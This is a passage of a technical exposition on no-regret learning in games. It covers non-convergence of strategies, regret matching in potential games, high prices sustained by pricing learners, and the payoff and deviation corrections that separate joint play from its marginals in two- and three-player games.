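In matching pennies, learners can keep moving without producing lasting correlation. Each player has only two actions, so every CCE is a CE, and μ̄ approaches the set of CEs. In a two-by-two game whose only Nash equilibrium is fully mixed, that equilibrium is also the only CE, so μ̄ approaches a product distribution however the strategies move.

In such games the strategies tend not to settle. In *On the Impossibility of Convergence of Mixed Strategies with No-Regret Learning*, Muthukumar, Phade and Sahai (2020) studied learners who see only the other player's realised actions, base their strategy on the frequencies of those actions, and have total regret of order √T, the best possible. They proved that even if the opponent plays its equilibrium strategy in every round, there is a positive probability that the learner's strategy does not converge.

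The proof has two parts. First, to keep regret that low, a learner must shift its strategy by an amount that does not shrink with t whenever the opponent's frequencies are off by order 1/√t. Second, an opponent who flips coins will repeatedly produce errors of that size by chance, so the learner's strategy keeps shifting in response to noise. The paper also conjectures that the strategies fail to converge when both players learn this way, and reports simulations in which this happened.

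Learners who see the opponent's exact probabilities avoid this noise, and the results for them are better. According to *Improved Last-iterate Convergence Properties for the FLBR-MWU Dynamics* (2026), optimistic gradient descent and the related extra-gradient method converge without averaging in two-player zero-sum games, while several variants of multiplicative weights do not. Most of the positive results are for zero-sum games.

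### Near a Nash equilibrium, or a strong CCE

Anagnostides and colleagues studied games outside the zero-sum class in which two players use optimistic mirror descent, the family of algorithms behind the three-by-three experiment in the previous section. They proved that, with a small enough learning rate and enough rounds, either the players' strategies come within ε of a Nash equilibrium in at least one round, or μ̄ is a strong CCE, meaning that every fixed deviation lowers the deviating player's payoff by at least some positive amount that depends on ε.

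The argument goes as follows:

1. A player's total regret is at most a constant, plus a term that grows when its payoffs change between rounds, minus a term that grows when its own strategy moves.
2. If neither strategy moves much, both players are close to best-responding, so they are near a Nash equilibrium. If they never get near one, at least one of them must keep moving.
3. If only one player moved, its payoff would keep rising. Payoffs are bounded, so this cannot go on for long, and the other player must be moving too.
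4. With a small learning rate, the negative term then outweighs the positive one for both players, and both regrets fall in proportion to the number of rounds.

In the three-by-three game, both players' regrets were negative after about 60 rounds. The players benefited from cycling: their total payoff under μ̄ was 0.98, compared with 0.58 at the game's only Nash equilibrium. In a zero-sum game, the two regrets add up to at least zero, so they cannot both be negative, and the learners must come close to a Nash equilibrium.

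Step 3 fails with three or more players, and step 2 requires a smoothness condition that multiplicative weights does not meet. The theorem also does not predict which outcome a given game will produce. The same paper tested four larger games. The learners essentially reached a Nash equilibrium in Liar's Dice, which is zero-sum, and appeared to reach one in Sheriff and Battleship, which are not. In the card game Goofspiel, they seemed to approach one for about 600 rounds, then behaved quite differently.

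### Potential games, and runs that only look settled

In a potential game, a single function of everyone's actions changes by exactly the deviating player's gain whenever one player deviates. The simplest case is a game in which all players get the same payoff. The function is a common measure of progress that other games lack, so we might expect learners to settle.

Whether regret matching converges to Nash equilibria in potential games was an open question for two decades. *Convergence of Regret Matching in Potential Games and Constrained Optimization* (Anagnostides, Tewolde and colleagues, 2025) shows that the answer depends on how the algorithm treats negative regrets. Regret matching+, which resets them to zero after every round, gets within ε of a Nash equilibrium after a number of rounds of order 1/ε⁴. Plain regret matching, which keeps them, can take exponentially long. In some two-player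 games with identical payoffs and m actions per player, the number of rounds it needs is at least m raised to a power proportional to m, even if the players start from uniform play.

The cause is similar to that of the lengthening cycles. The one action that would help has built up a large negative regret, and regret matching does not play it until that regret becomes positive. This takes longer and longer, and the strategies make no progress in the meantime. By contrast, μ̄ is within ε of a CCE after about 1/ε² rounds, because regret matching has low regret in any game. A flat plot of the strategies therefore does not show that the players have reached a Nash equilibrium. Computing each player's best response to the current strategies checks this directly.

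### Why lower regret does not make the average a product

Soleymani and Piliouras are one of three groups that proved in 2026 that every player's total regret can stay below a constant. The other two proofs are in *Constant Individual Regret in General Games* and *Constant regret in general games via higher-order optimism*. According to Soleymani and Piliouras, the three bounds grow with the number of players n like n²¹, n³ and √n. For three players, n²¹ is already about 10 billion.

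Such fast convergence to the set of CCEs need not remove the correlation, because a regret bound limits how much a player could gain from a fixed action but does not limit the covariances. In the costly-tie game, players who follow the six-step cycle have a total regret of −2T, which is better than any constant bound, and their average joint play stays as far from a product as it was after the first cycle. Their regret is low because their correlated play avoids ties.

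*The concentration game* (2026) finds that when multiplicative weights settles on a pure equilibrium, as it does in some potential games, its regret is lower than the general bound. But low regret does not imply that the strategies have settled.

### Correlation among human players

Friedman and colleagues ran a laboratory experiment to see whether people, like these algorithms, end up with correlated play when they simply react to their past payoffs, without any signal or communication. They recruited 274 subjects for 24 online sessions. Each subject played eight paid games of 50 rounds, with a new partner for each game. Half the sessions used Moulin and Vial's cyclic game, in which a win pays 200 points, a loss 100 and a tie nothing. The other half used Chicken, in which each player is tempted to be aggressive but both do badly if both are.

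In the low-information sessions, subjects did not see the other player's payoffs or actions. Bars on the screen showed either what each action would have earned (counterfactual feedback) or what it had earned on average. In the high-information sessions, subjects also saw the other player's payoffs and choices. The analysis used the last 30 rounds of each game.

In the cyclic game, subjects tied in 15% to 22% of rounds, depending on the treatment. Independent players with the same marginals would have tied about a third of the time. In every treatment, each of the three tied action pairs was less common than any of the other six. With 15% ties, the average payoff is about 128 points, compared with 100 at the Nash equilibrium and 150 for players who never tie.

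This is good evidence that play was not independent overall, but the figures pool many pairs of subjects, and pooling can itself create correlation. In the paper's simulations, the pooled frequencies were close to one sixth on each non-tie pair of actions, yet in most single runs the two most common pairs made up at least 60% of rounds. The results for individual pairs of subjects are therefore important. Depending on the treatment, between 20% and 43% of these pairs had average payoffs that a CE could produce, and such payoffs make up only 11% of the possible range.

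Chicken shows the effect of pooling more clearly. With low information and counterfactual feedback, (aggressive, cautious) and (cautious, aggressive) had frequencies of 0.40 and 0.45, which looks as if a traffic light were coordinating the players. But most pairs had settled on one of these two Nash equilibria, so most of the correlation came from differences between pairs. With high information, subjects mostly cooperated: both played cautiously in 58% of rounds with counterfactual feedback and in 44% with the other kind. This is not a CE, because either player could earn 600 instead of 500 by being aggressive. People who can see each other's choices and payoffs may behave in ways that regret-based learning does not predict.

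### Learned prices

Correlation between learners can weaken competition. Suppose two firms sell the same product and each chooses a price. The cheaper firm gets all the customers, and the firms split them if their prices are equal. Each firm wants to undercut the other, so in a Nash equilibrium the price is close to cost. Maiti, Liu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Revisiting the Bertrand Paradox via Equilibrium Analysis of No-regret Learners* that prices can be higher in a CCE. For any demand that does not rise with the price, there is a CCE in which both firms always charge the same randomly drawn price and each earns at least 1/(4e²), or 3.4%, of a monopolist's profit. In their numerical results, each firm earns about 1/e, or 37%, of that profit in the best such CCE.

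We can derive the figure of 1/e when costs are zero, prices can take any value from 0 to 1, and customers buy at any price up to 1. Suppose both firms charge the same random price x, so each earns half its mean, which we call U. A firm that instead commits to a price p gets all the customers whenever x is above p, so it earns p times the probability that x > p. It gains nothing by doing this if that probability is at most U/p for every p. The mean of x is the area under this probability curve, so it is at most U + U ln(1/U). Setting this bound equal to the mean, 2U, gives ln(1/U) = 1, so U = 1/e and the average price is about 0.74.

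This CCE is not a CE, because a firm told to charge p knows that the other will also charge p and would gain by charging slightly less. In a CE, therefore, neither firm earns more than one price step's worth of profit, as Maiti and colleagues proved for equal costs. Prices fall if both firms use algorithms with vanishing swap regret, but high prices remain possible if only one does. As the number of firms grows, their combined profit in any CCE falls exponentially, apart from a term of the order of one price step.

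The high-price result proves that some no-regret algorithms could sustain these prices, but Maiti and colleagues say it does not cover every such algorithm. *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026) constructs a CCE with arbitrarily high prices, yet in its simulations regret-minimising pricing agents reliably reached the competitive price. Standard algorithms may therefore be less of a concern than the theory alone suggests, though this depends on the algorithm.

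Even among algorithms with vanishing swap regret, learning rates can affect the outcome. Maiti and colleagues simulated two such learners for 10 million rounds, with costs of 0 for one firm and c for the other. In theory, the lower-cost firm could charge close to c and take the whole market. When c was 0.5, its most common price was near 0.5. When c was 1, its most common price was only about 0.8. That price was higher when the other firm had a higher learning rate and lower when the lower-cost firm had a higher learning rate.

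## Two players: what the marginals keep and what they lose

A learner that trains against copies of itself usually has to face opponents afterwards that do not share its training history. MacQueen and Wright (2023) explain in *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* that a developer then has to extract the learner's marginal from the joint play and use it on its own. Marginals also take less memory. For two players with 1,000 actions each, storing the two marginals takes 2,000 numbers, compared with a million for the joint distribution.

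When an analyst tests a correlated joint policy in a two-player game by computing best responses against its marginals, the best responses and their values are correct. But the test compares those values with what each player earns when both play their marginals, which can differ from what the player earns under the joint policy.

### The identity

Let U_i be player i's average payoff over the run, which is also its expected payoff under μ̄. If player i had played a fixed action d throughout, it would have earned

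(1/T) Σ_t u_i(d, x_-i^t) = u_i(d, x̄_-i).

The two sides are equal because player i's payoff from d is a weighted average over the opponent's actions, so averaging the payoffs gives the same result as averaging the opponent's strategies. MacQueen (2023), in *A Proof that Coarse Correlated Equilibrium Implies Nash Equilibrium...*, proves the same for any joint distribution over two players' actions. A player who always plays d ignores what its own recommendation would reveal about the opponent, so only the opponent's overall action frequencies matter.

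Let B_i be the value of the best fixed action, the maximum of u_i(d, x̄_-i) over d. Player i's external regret and its marginal gap both start from B_i, but subtract different payoffs:

external regret_i = B_i − U_i

marginal gap_i = B_i − u_i(x̄_i, x̄_-i).

Subtracting the first line from the second gives

marginal gap_i = external regret_i + C_i, where C_i = U_i − u_i(x̄_i, x̄_-i).

The payoff correction C_i is player i's expected payoff under the joint policy minus their expected payoff when both players independently play their marginals. The identity is exact for every two-player game, algorithm and number of rounds. It also holds for joint distributions that no learner produced, if we replace the regret with player i's best gain from a fixed deviation.

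For the drivers who take turns at the crossing, the regret is −0.5 and the correction is 0.5 − (−1) = 1.5, so the marginal gap is −0.5 + 1.5 = 1.

The marginals determine B_i exactly, so a program that stores only the marginals needs one more number per player, the average payoff U_i, to compute the regrets and hence the CCE gap of μ̄.

### What the correlation is worth

The payoff correction is the sum, over all pairs of actions, of the payoff times the covariance from the earlier derivation:

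C_i = Σ_a Σ_b u_i(a,b) Cov_t(x_1^t(a), x_2^t(b)).

When each player has two actions, all four covariances have the same size c, with a plus sign on (a,a) and (b,b) and a minus sign on the other two pairs. The sum then reduces to

C_i = c × [u_i(a,a) − u_i(a,b) − u_i(b,a) + u_i(b,b)].

The bracket measures how much the effect of one player's action depends on the other's. Adding to player i's payoff an amount that depends on only one player's action changes neither the bracket nor C_i. Correlation therefore has no effect on the average payoff if the payoff is a sum of separate contributions from the two actions. Since c is at most 1/4, C_i is at most a quarter of the bracket.

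C_i can be negative, but never lower than minus the player's regret. The marginal x̄_i is a mixture of fixed actions, and the best of them does at least as well against x̄_-i as the mixture does. The marginal gap is therefore never negative, so

C_i ≥ −external regret_i.

If player i's regret is at most ε, its average payoff is at least its expected payoff minus ε when both players draw their actions independently from their marginals. Correlation between no-regret learners may therefore raise a player's payoff or leave it unchanged, but cannot lower it by more than ε.

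Negative regret makes the inequality stronger. If a player's regret is −r, the player's payoff under the joint policy must be at least r higher than under independent play of the marginals. In the strong CCEs of Anagnostides and colleagues, both players have negative regret, so dropping the correlation is certain to lower both payoffs. In their three-by-three game, player 1's regret was about −0.152. Independent play of the marginals would have lowered player 1's payoff from 0.479 to 0.228, a correction of 0.251. Player 1's marginal gap is the sum of the regret and the correction, 0.099.

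The inequality compares joint play with play of the same marginals, not with Nash equilibrium, which may have different marginals and may pay more. Ostrovski and van Strien (2013) proved in *Payoff Performance of Fictitious Play* that the average joint play of continuous-time, two-player fictitious play approaches the set of CCEs. In many games fictitious play pays both players more than Nash equilibrium does, and in others Nash equilibrium does better. They also proved that any two-player game is linearly equivalent to one in which fictitious play beats Nash equilibrium for both players. Two games are linearly equivalent if we can turn one into the other by rescaling each player's payoffs and adding amounts that depend only on the opponent's action, which leaves every best response unchanged. Such additions can reverse a comparison with Nash equilibrium, but they do not change the regrets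 or C_i.

### Zero-sum games

In a two-player zero-sum game, u_1 + u_2 = 0 for every pair of actions, so whatever one player gains from the correlation the other loses, and C_1 + C_2 = 0. Adding the identities for the two players gives

marginal gap_1 + marginal gap_2 = external regret_1 + external regret_2.

Neither gap can be negative, so each is at most the sum of the two regrets. If both regrets are at most ε, neither player can gain more than 2ε by deviating from the marginals, so the average strategies form a 2ε-Nash equilibrium. This classical theorem justifies averaging strategies in poker programs and other zero-sum applications.

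The payoffs also agree to within ε, because each correction is at least −ε and the two corrections sum to zero. MacQueen proves both bounds for every ε-CCE. The bounds extend to constant-sum games, because adding a constant to a player's payoffs does not change anyone's incentives.

An example from matching pennies shows that the factor of 2 is necessary. Player 1 wins 1 if the actions match and loses 1 otherwise. Suppose the joint probabilities are 0.325 for (a,a), 0.175 for (a,b), 0.275 for (b,a) and 0.225 for (b,b). Player 1 wins 0.1 on average but would win 0.2 by always playing a, because player 2 plays a 60% of the time. Player 2 loses 0.1 on average but would break even with either fixed action, because player 1 plays a half the time. Both regrets are therefore 0.1. If the players instead draw their actions independently from the same marginals, each averages 0, so player 1's marginal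 gap is 0.2, twice the regret, and player 2's is 0.

Testing the marginals to a given accuracy may therefore take longer than testing the joint policy. For the marginals to be within 0.01 of a Nash equilibrium, the regrets must be at most 0.005. With ten actions, the multiplicative weights bound guarantees this after about 368,000 rounds, which is four times as many as it requires for a CCE gap of 0.01.

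In a zero-sum game, player 2's gain from deviating is player 1's loss, so against any opponent, player 1's marginal x̄_1 earns at most 2ε less than it does against x̄_2. MacQueen and Wright call this kind of shortfall the strategy's vulnerability.

Von Neumann's minimax theorem follows from the same sum. In a zero-sum game, the two marginal gaps add up to the most player 1 can earn against x̄_2 minus the least player 1 can earn with x̄_1. No-regret learning makes this difference arbitrarily small, so the most player 1 can guarantee equals the lowest payoff player 2 can hold player 1 to.

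### When the marginals are not an equilibrium

Outside zero-sum games, both corrections can be positive at once. The table below gives player 1's figures for the examples that follow and for two from earlier sections.

| History | Average payoff U_1 | Best fixed action B_1 | Payoff of marginals | Regret | C_1 | Marginal gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers take turns | 0.5 | 0 | −1 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
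| Learners in the three-by-three game | 0.479 | 0.327 | 0.228 | −0.152 | 0.251 | 0.099 |
| Matching, different favourites | 0.5 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Alternating Left and Right | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Costly ties, six-step cycle | 0 | −2 | −2 | −2 | 2 | 0 |
| Costly ties, tie every round | −6 | −2 | −2 | 4 | −4 | 0 |
| Alternating A and B, with a safe action | 3 | 2 | 1.5 | −1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

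MacQueen and Wright use a game in which both players want to match but prefer different actions. Each cell lists player 1's payoff, then player 2's.

| | Player 2 plays a | Player 2 plays b |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 plays a** | 1, 0 | −1, −1 |
| **Player 1 plays b** | −1, −1 | 0, 1 |

Suppose the players alternate between (a,a) and (b,b), so that each averages 0.5. If player 1 always played a, it would match player 2 half the time and average 0. If it always played b, it would average −0.5. The best fixed action is therefore 0.5 worse than alternating. The game is symmetric apart from the names of the actions, so the same holds for player 2, and μ̄ is a CCE with a margin of 0.5.

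Both marginals are fifty-fifty. When the players use them independently, each of the four cells has probability 1/4 and each player averages (1 − 1 − 1 + 0)/4 = −0.25. Player 1 can now gain 0.25 by always playing a, because that still averages 0. Player 2 can gain 0.25 by always playing b. If both made these changes at once, they would play (a,b) in every round and get −1 each, the lowest payoff in the game.

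If the players keep alternating, the gap measured from the marginals will still be 0.25 after a million rounds. An analyst who saw only the marginals might wrongly conclude that the learners needed more training.

The other example comes from Celli, Marchesi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Correlate in Multi-Player General-Sum Sequential Games*:

| | Player 2 plays Left | Player 2 plays Right |
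|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 plays Left** | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| **Player 1 plays Right** | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |

For each player, Left always gives a payoff of 1, and Right gives 1 only if the other player also chooses Right. The players alternate between both choosing Left and both choosing Right. Each gets 1 in every round, the highest payoff in the game, so no fixed action could have done better and both regrets are 0. If they drew their actions independently from their marginals, player 1 would choose Right against Left a quarter of the time and average 3/4. Always choosing Left would still give player 1 a payoff of 1, so its marginal gap is 1/4.

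The CCE inequality holds with equality here, so the whole marginal gap comes from the payoff correction and none from negative regret. Because Celli and colleagues chose these strategies by hand, the game alone does not show that ordinary algorithms fail in this way. Their experiment with regret matching, described below, shows that they do.

### When the marginals are an equilibrium with a different payoff

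The marginal gap can be zero even when the marginals don't describe the joint play. In the rock-paper-scissors game with a penalty for ties, the six-step cycle gives each player a uniform marginal. Hartline notes that uniform play is the game's only Nash equilibrium, so the marginal gap is exactly 0.

But the players in the cycle never tie, and they average 0 per round. Under independent uniform play they would tie a third of the time and average (1 − 1 − 6)/3 = −2. The correction of 2 cancels the regret of −2, so the marginals are an equilibrium, although using them to forecast the players' payoffs gives an error of 2 per round, a third of the penalty for a tie.

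In the run where the players tie in every round, the marginals are also uniform with a marginal gap of 0, but each player has a regret of 4. C_i is −4, the lowest value that C_i ≥ −external regret_i allows.

The CCE gap can therefore be −2 or 4 for the same marginals, even when the marginal gap is 0. In a general two-player game, neither test can replace the other, because a small marginal gap is evidence about the product of marginals and only the regrets are evidence about the joint policy.

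### Averages that another action dominates

Averaging can also turn sensible strategies into a strictly dominated one. Gibson (2013), in *Regret Minimization in Non-Zero-Sum Games...*, gives a game in which the players alternate between (A,a) and (B,b) without positive regret, yet a third action, C, strictly dominates player 1's average strategy. The following payoffs for player 1 produce the same effect. Player 2's payoff is always 0, so player 2 never has regret.

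| | Player 2 plays a | Player 2 plays b |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 3 | 0 |
| **B** | 0 | 3 |
| **C** | 2 | 2 |

Player 1 earns 3 in every round by playing A against a and B against b. It would have averaged 1.5 by always playing A or always playing B, and 2 by always playing C, so its regret is −1 per round. Its average strategy is to play A and B with probability 1/2 each. However the opponent plays, this mixture earns 1.5 in expectation and C earns 2.

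Player 1 played a best response in every round, A against a and B against b. These actions are good only if player 1 knows which one to use, and the marginal discards that information. In this game, the average strategy is a mistake no matter how the opponent behaves.

Gibson proved that some algorithms avoid dominated strategies in their current play. His theorem applies to learners, including regret matching, that give no probability to an action with negative regret if another action has higher regret. After finitely many rounds, such a learner never again puts positive probability on all the actions of a strictly dominated mixture in the same round. In the game above, it would stop mixing A and B within a round. It could still switch from A to B between rounds, so the theorem does not rule out a dominated average strategy.

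The joint policy itself can also include dominated actions, and its marginals keep those actions but lose the benefit of correlation. In another of Gibson's games, player 1's payoffs against a and b are 1 and 0 for A, 0 and 2 for B, and −1 and 1 for C, so B strictly dominates C. A joint distribution with probability 1/2 on (A,a) and 1/4 each on (B,b) and (C,b) gives player 1 an average of 1.25. The best fixed action, B, gives only 1, so player 1 does better following the joint policy even though it recommends C a quarter of the time. If the players use the marginals independently, player 1 still plays C a quarter of the time but averages only 0.5, and would gain 0.5 by switching to B.

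*No-regret Dynamics and Fictitious Play* (2012) shows that the set of CCEs can even contain joint play that uses only strictly dominated actions. *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (2026) gives an example in a congestion game, where players choose resources whose cost rises as more players use them. Each of two drivers picks one of two roads and may add a useless detour, which always raises the cost. In the CCE, the drivers use different roads, chosen at random, and both take the detour.

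An example shows why neither driver gains by switching to a fixed action. Suppose a road has a cost of 1 for a driver alone on it and 2 for each driver if they share it, and the detour adds 0.1. A driver who follows the recommendation has a cost of 1.1. A driver who always takes the first road without the detour meets the other driver half the time, for an average cost of 1.5. If both drivers instead choose independently from their marginals, they also meet half the time but still take the detour, so each has an average cost of 1.6. Each driver's marginal gap is only 0.1 even though the marginals consist entirely of dominated actions, so the size of the gap is a poor guide to how sensible the strategies are.

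### Regret matching on a variant of Shapley's game

Celli and colleagues tested whether a standard algorithm also leaves the marginals away from equilibrium. They ran regret matching on a version of Shapley's game in which player 1 gets 2 instead of 1 in the middle cell:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Row 2** | 0, 0 | 2, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Row 3** | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |

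They then measured how far the joint average and the product of the average strategies were from a CCE. For a product, this is the same as the distance from a Nash equilibrium. The joint average approaches the set of CCEs, but the product's distance rises and falls in cycles, with no tendency towards zero.

To see how a gap can arise, suppose play spent equal time in each of the six cells where at least one player gets a nonzero payoff. Player 1 would average (1 + 2 + 1)/6 = 2/3. Always playing row 2 would also average 2/3, so player 1's regret would be 0. Both marginals would be uniform, and if the players drew independently from them, player 1 would average only 4/9, a marginal gap of 2/9, or about 0.22. Under regret matching, each stretch on one cell tends to be longer than the last, so time is not split equally among the six cells, and the marginals and the gap keep changing.

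This does not fade, partly because of how regret matching chooses its actions. Suppose player 1's largest average regret is ε > 0. Regret matching then plays only actions with positive regret, which would have earned more against player 2's average strategy x̄_2 than player 1 received. The best action would have earned ε more than player 1 received, so every action it plays has a payoff within ε of the best response to x̄_2. *No-regret Dynamics and Fictitious Play* proves this for a large class of no-regret algorithms.

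Each player's current strategy is therefore close to a best response to the other's current average. But the player's own average mixes responses to all the opponent's earlier averages, and some of those responses do poorly against the opponent's current average. In a zero-sum game the corrections cancel and the mixture still works. In Shapley's game and its variants, the opponent's average keeps moving, so out-of-date responses keep their weight in the mixture.

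For payoffs between 0 and 1, *On the Approximation Performance of Fictitious Play in Finite Games* (2011) gives two-player games in which the average strategies of fictitious play do not get significantly closer to a Nash equilibrium than 1/2. For no-regret play in general, the marginal gap can come arbitrarily close to 1. In one example, player 1 has ten actions that each give a payoff of 1 if they match player 2's action and 0 otherwise, plus a safe action that always gives 1. Player 2's payoff is constant. If the players cycle through the ten matching actions together, player 1 gets 1 per round and has no regret. Independent draws from the marginals match only a tenth of the time, so player 1 gets 0.1 on average and can gain 0.9 by switching to the safe action. With n matching actions, the gap is 1 − 1/n.

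### Games that are nearly zero-sum

Gibson also derived a bound for nearly zero-sum games. If both players' average regrets are at most ε and |u_1 + u_2| never exceeds δ, the average strategies form a 2(ε + δ)-Nash equilibrium.

The bound follows from the identity. Adding the two players' corrections gives the expected value of u_1 + u_2 under the joint policy minus its expected value under the product of marginals. Both values lie between −δ and δ, so C_1 + C_2 ≤ 2δ, and

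marginal gap_1 + marginal gap_2 = external regret_1 + external regret_2 + C_1 + C_2 ≤ 2ε + 2δ.

Neither gap is negative, so each is at most 2(ε + δ). With δ = 0 this is the zero-sum theorem.

Gibson was motivated by poker programs trained on "tilted" games, in which developers had changed the payoffs to encourage aggressive play. The resulting strategies could defeat top professionals in two-player limit Texas Hold'em. Tilted games are no longer zero-sum, so the classical theorem did not explain why the average strategies played well. If, for example, at most 10 chips change hands and the winner receives a 5% bonus, the payoffs sum to at most 0.5 chips, and Gibson's bound is 1 chip plus 2ε.

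The derivation uses only the difference between two expected values of u_1 + u_2, so we can tighten the bound slightly by replacing 2δ with the range of u_1 + u_2, its highest value minus its lowest. In the tilted game the sum lies between 0 and 0.5 chips, which halves the 2δ term and makes the bound 0.5 chips plus 2ε. This version is also correct for constant-sum games, where the range is 0 even if the constant is large.

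No bound that uses only the range can be much better. In the game with the safe action, the range is 1 and the regrets are at most 0, while player 1's marginal gap is 1 − 1/n.

We can tighten the bound further if we know how strong the correlation is. The difference between the two expected values is at most the range times the total variation distance between μ̄ and the product of marginals, which is the share of the probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. In MacQueen and Wright's game, the payoffs sum to 1 when the players match and −2 when they don't, so δ is 2 and Gibson's bound, with ε = 0, is 4. That is more than any player could gain in a game whose payoffs run from −1 to 1. The payoff sum has a range of 3 and half of the probability would have to move, so C_1 + C_2 is at most 1.5. Adding the two regrets of −0.5 each gives a bound of 0.5 on the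 sum of the two marginal gaps. This bound is exact, since each player's gap is 0.25.

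## Three or more players: best responses to correlated opponents

With one opponent, the payoff of a fixed action depends only on how often the opponent plays each of its actions. With two opponents, it can also depend on which actions they play together, which their marginals don't capture. A best response computed against the marginals can therefore be the wrong action, or the right action with the wrong value.

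### The deviation correction

Suppose player 1 had played a fixed action d in every round against players 2 and 3. Their average joint play is the product of their marginals plus a covariance for each pair of actions, so player 1 would have averaged

u_1(d, x̄_2, x̄_3) + Σ_b Σ_c u_1(d,b,c) Cov_t(x_2^t(b), x_3^t(c)).

The first term is the payoff of d against the product of the marginals, and the second is the error from using it.

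As before, let B_i be what player i's best fixed action would have earned over the run. Let P_i be the value of its best response to the product of the others' marginals. These are equal with two players but can differ with three or more. The deviation correction is their difference, D_i = P_i − B_i. The regret B_i − U_i and the payoff correction C_i = U_i − u_i(x̄) are the same as before, but the marginal gap is now P_i − u_i(x̄). This gives the full identity:

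marginal gap_i = external regret_i + C_i + D_i.

It holds for any number of players and any history. With two players, D_i is zero, which leaves the identity from the previous section. D_i is also zero in polymatrix games, where a player's payoff is a sum of separate payoffs against each opponent.

D_i depends only on how the opponents are correlated with each other, because a player who commits to a fixed action no longer randomises. C_i also depends on how player i is correlated with them. In the earlier cycle (a,a,a), (a,b,b), (b,a,b), (b,b,a), any two players look independent, so D_i is zero for every player whatever the payoffs, but C_i can be nonzero.

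### A best response that never wins

Suppose players 2 and 3 each choose 0 or 1 and each get 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. Player 1 bets on whether they will match, and gets 1 for a correct bet on a mismatch and 0.6 for a correct bet on a match. Over the run, players 2 and 3 alternate between (0,0) and (1,1), so each plays 0 half the time.

| Player 1's bet | Value against the marginals | Value against the true joint play |
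|---|---|---|
| Mismatch | 0.5 | 0 |
| Match | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The best response to the marginals is to bet on a mismatch, which never happens.

If player 1 bets on a match in every round, it averages 0.6 and has no regret. Players 2 and 3 get 1 per round and would have averaged 1/2 with a fixed choice, so the joint policy is a coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE). If everyone played their marginals independently, player 1 would average 0.3. So C_1 is 0.3, D_1 is 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1, and player 1's marginal gap is 0.2. Switching its bet would lower player 1's average payoff by 0.6 against the play that actually occurred, but an analyst who looked only at the marginals would conclude that the switch would raise it by 0.2.

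If player 1 instead bets on a mismatch in every round, it always gets 0 and has a regret of 0.6. But its marginal gap is zero, because betting on a mismatch is the best response to the marginals. Players 2 and 3 also have zero gap, since any choice matches an independent fair coin half the time. The marginals are therefore an exact Nash equilibrium.

Much weaker correlation also changes the best response. If the covariance between the two opponents' probabilities of playing 0 is c, a bet on a mismatch is worth 0.5 − 2c and a bet on a match is worth 0.3 + 1.2c. The match bet is better once c exceeds 1/16, a quarter of the largest possible covariance.

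Ordinary learners can produce enough correlation to cause this mistake. In the three-by-three game of Anagnostides and colleagues, the two learners almost never landed in the three cells where neither gets a positive payoff. Suppose a spectator can bet either that they will land in those cells, which pays 1 if correct, or that they won't, which pays 0.4. The first bet is better against the product of the learners' marginals, where the bets are worth 0.33 and 0.27, but the second is better against their true joint play, where the bets are worth about 0.015 and 0.39. The spectator's bet does not affect the learners' payoffs, so they would play the same way without the spectator.

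### The right equilibrium with the wrong value

In the other example, player 1 also chooses 0 or 1. It gets 0 if players 2 and 3 both choose the number player 1 did not choose, and 1 otherwise. Players 2 and 3 each get 1 when player 1 gets 0, and 0 otherwise.

If all three players toss fair coins, player 1 gets 0 a quarter of the time and averages 3/4, while the other two average 1/4. No player can gain by choosing a fixed number, because the payoff probabilities stay the same. Uniform play is therefore a Nash equilibrium.

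Now suppose players 2 and 3 alternate between (0,0) and (1,1), while player 1 still tosses a coin. The marginals stay the same, but the payoffs change.

| | Average payoff | Best fixed action | Regret | C_i | D_i | Marginal gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | −1/4 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Player 2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | −1/4 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| Player 3 | 1/2 | 1/4 | −1/4 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |

No player has positive regret, so the joint policy is a coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE). Its marginals are exactly a Nash equilibrium, but player 1 gets 3/4 at that equilibrium and averaged 1/2 in the run.

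The opponents' alternation in this sequence is hand-picked. If all three players run multiplicative weights and start from uniform play, each player's two actions always have equal payoffs, so the strategies never change and player 1 averages 3/4. Player 1 also does badly if it runs multiplicative weights against the alternating opponents. With a learning rate of 0.1, it averages about 0.488, because after each round of (0,0) it leans slightly towards 0, just before the opponents switch to 1.

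The example shows that correlation can hurt a no-regret player when there are at least three players. With two players it cannot, because C_i is at least −external regret_i. With more players, the marginal gap is still never negative, but this now gives only

C_i ≥ −external regret_i − D_i.

When D_i is positive, a player without regret can lose up to D_i from the correlation, and player 1 loses exactly that much here. *No-regret Dynamics and Fictitious Play* proves that in two-player games, if the marginals approach Nash equilibria and the largest regrets go to zero, the average payoffs approach Nash payoffs. In this three-player example, the marginals are a Nash equilibrium throughout and player 1 has zero regret, but its average payoff stays 1/4 below the Nash payoff.

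We can make the game constant-sum by halving the payoffs of players 2 and 3, so that the three payoffs always add up to 1. In any constant-sum game, the corrections C_i add up to zero, because the total payoff is the same under every joint distribution. Adding the identities for all players then gives

Σ_i marginal gap_i = Σ_i external regret_i + Σ_i D_i.

Two-player zero-sum games have no D_i, so their marginals are close to equilibrium when regrets are small. With three players, the marginals may not be close to equilibrium even when all regrets are zero. Suppose player 1 also has a safe action that always pays 1/2 and gives the other two 1/4 each. Player 1 plays it in every round, while players 2 and 3 keep alternating. All of player 1's actions average 1/2 against this alternation, and the other two get 1/4 whatever they do, so all regrets are zero. But against the marginals, player 1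 would average 3/4 by choosing either 0 or 1. Player 1's marginal gap is therefore 1/4, all of it from D_1.

### Teams with and without a shared signal

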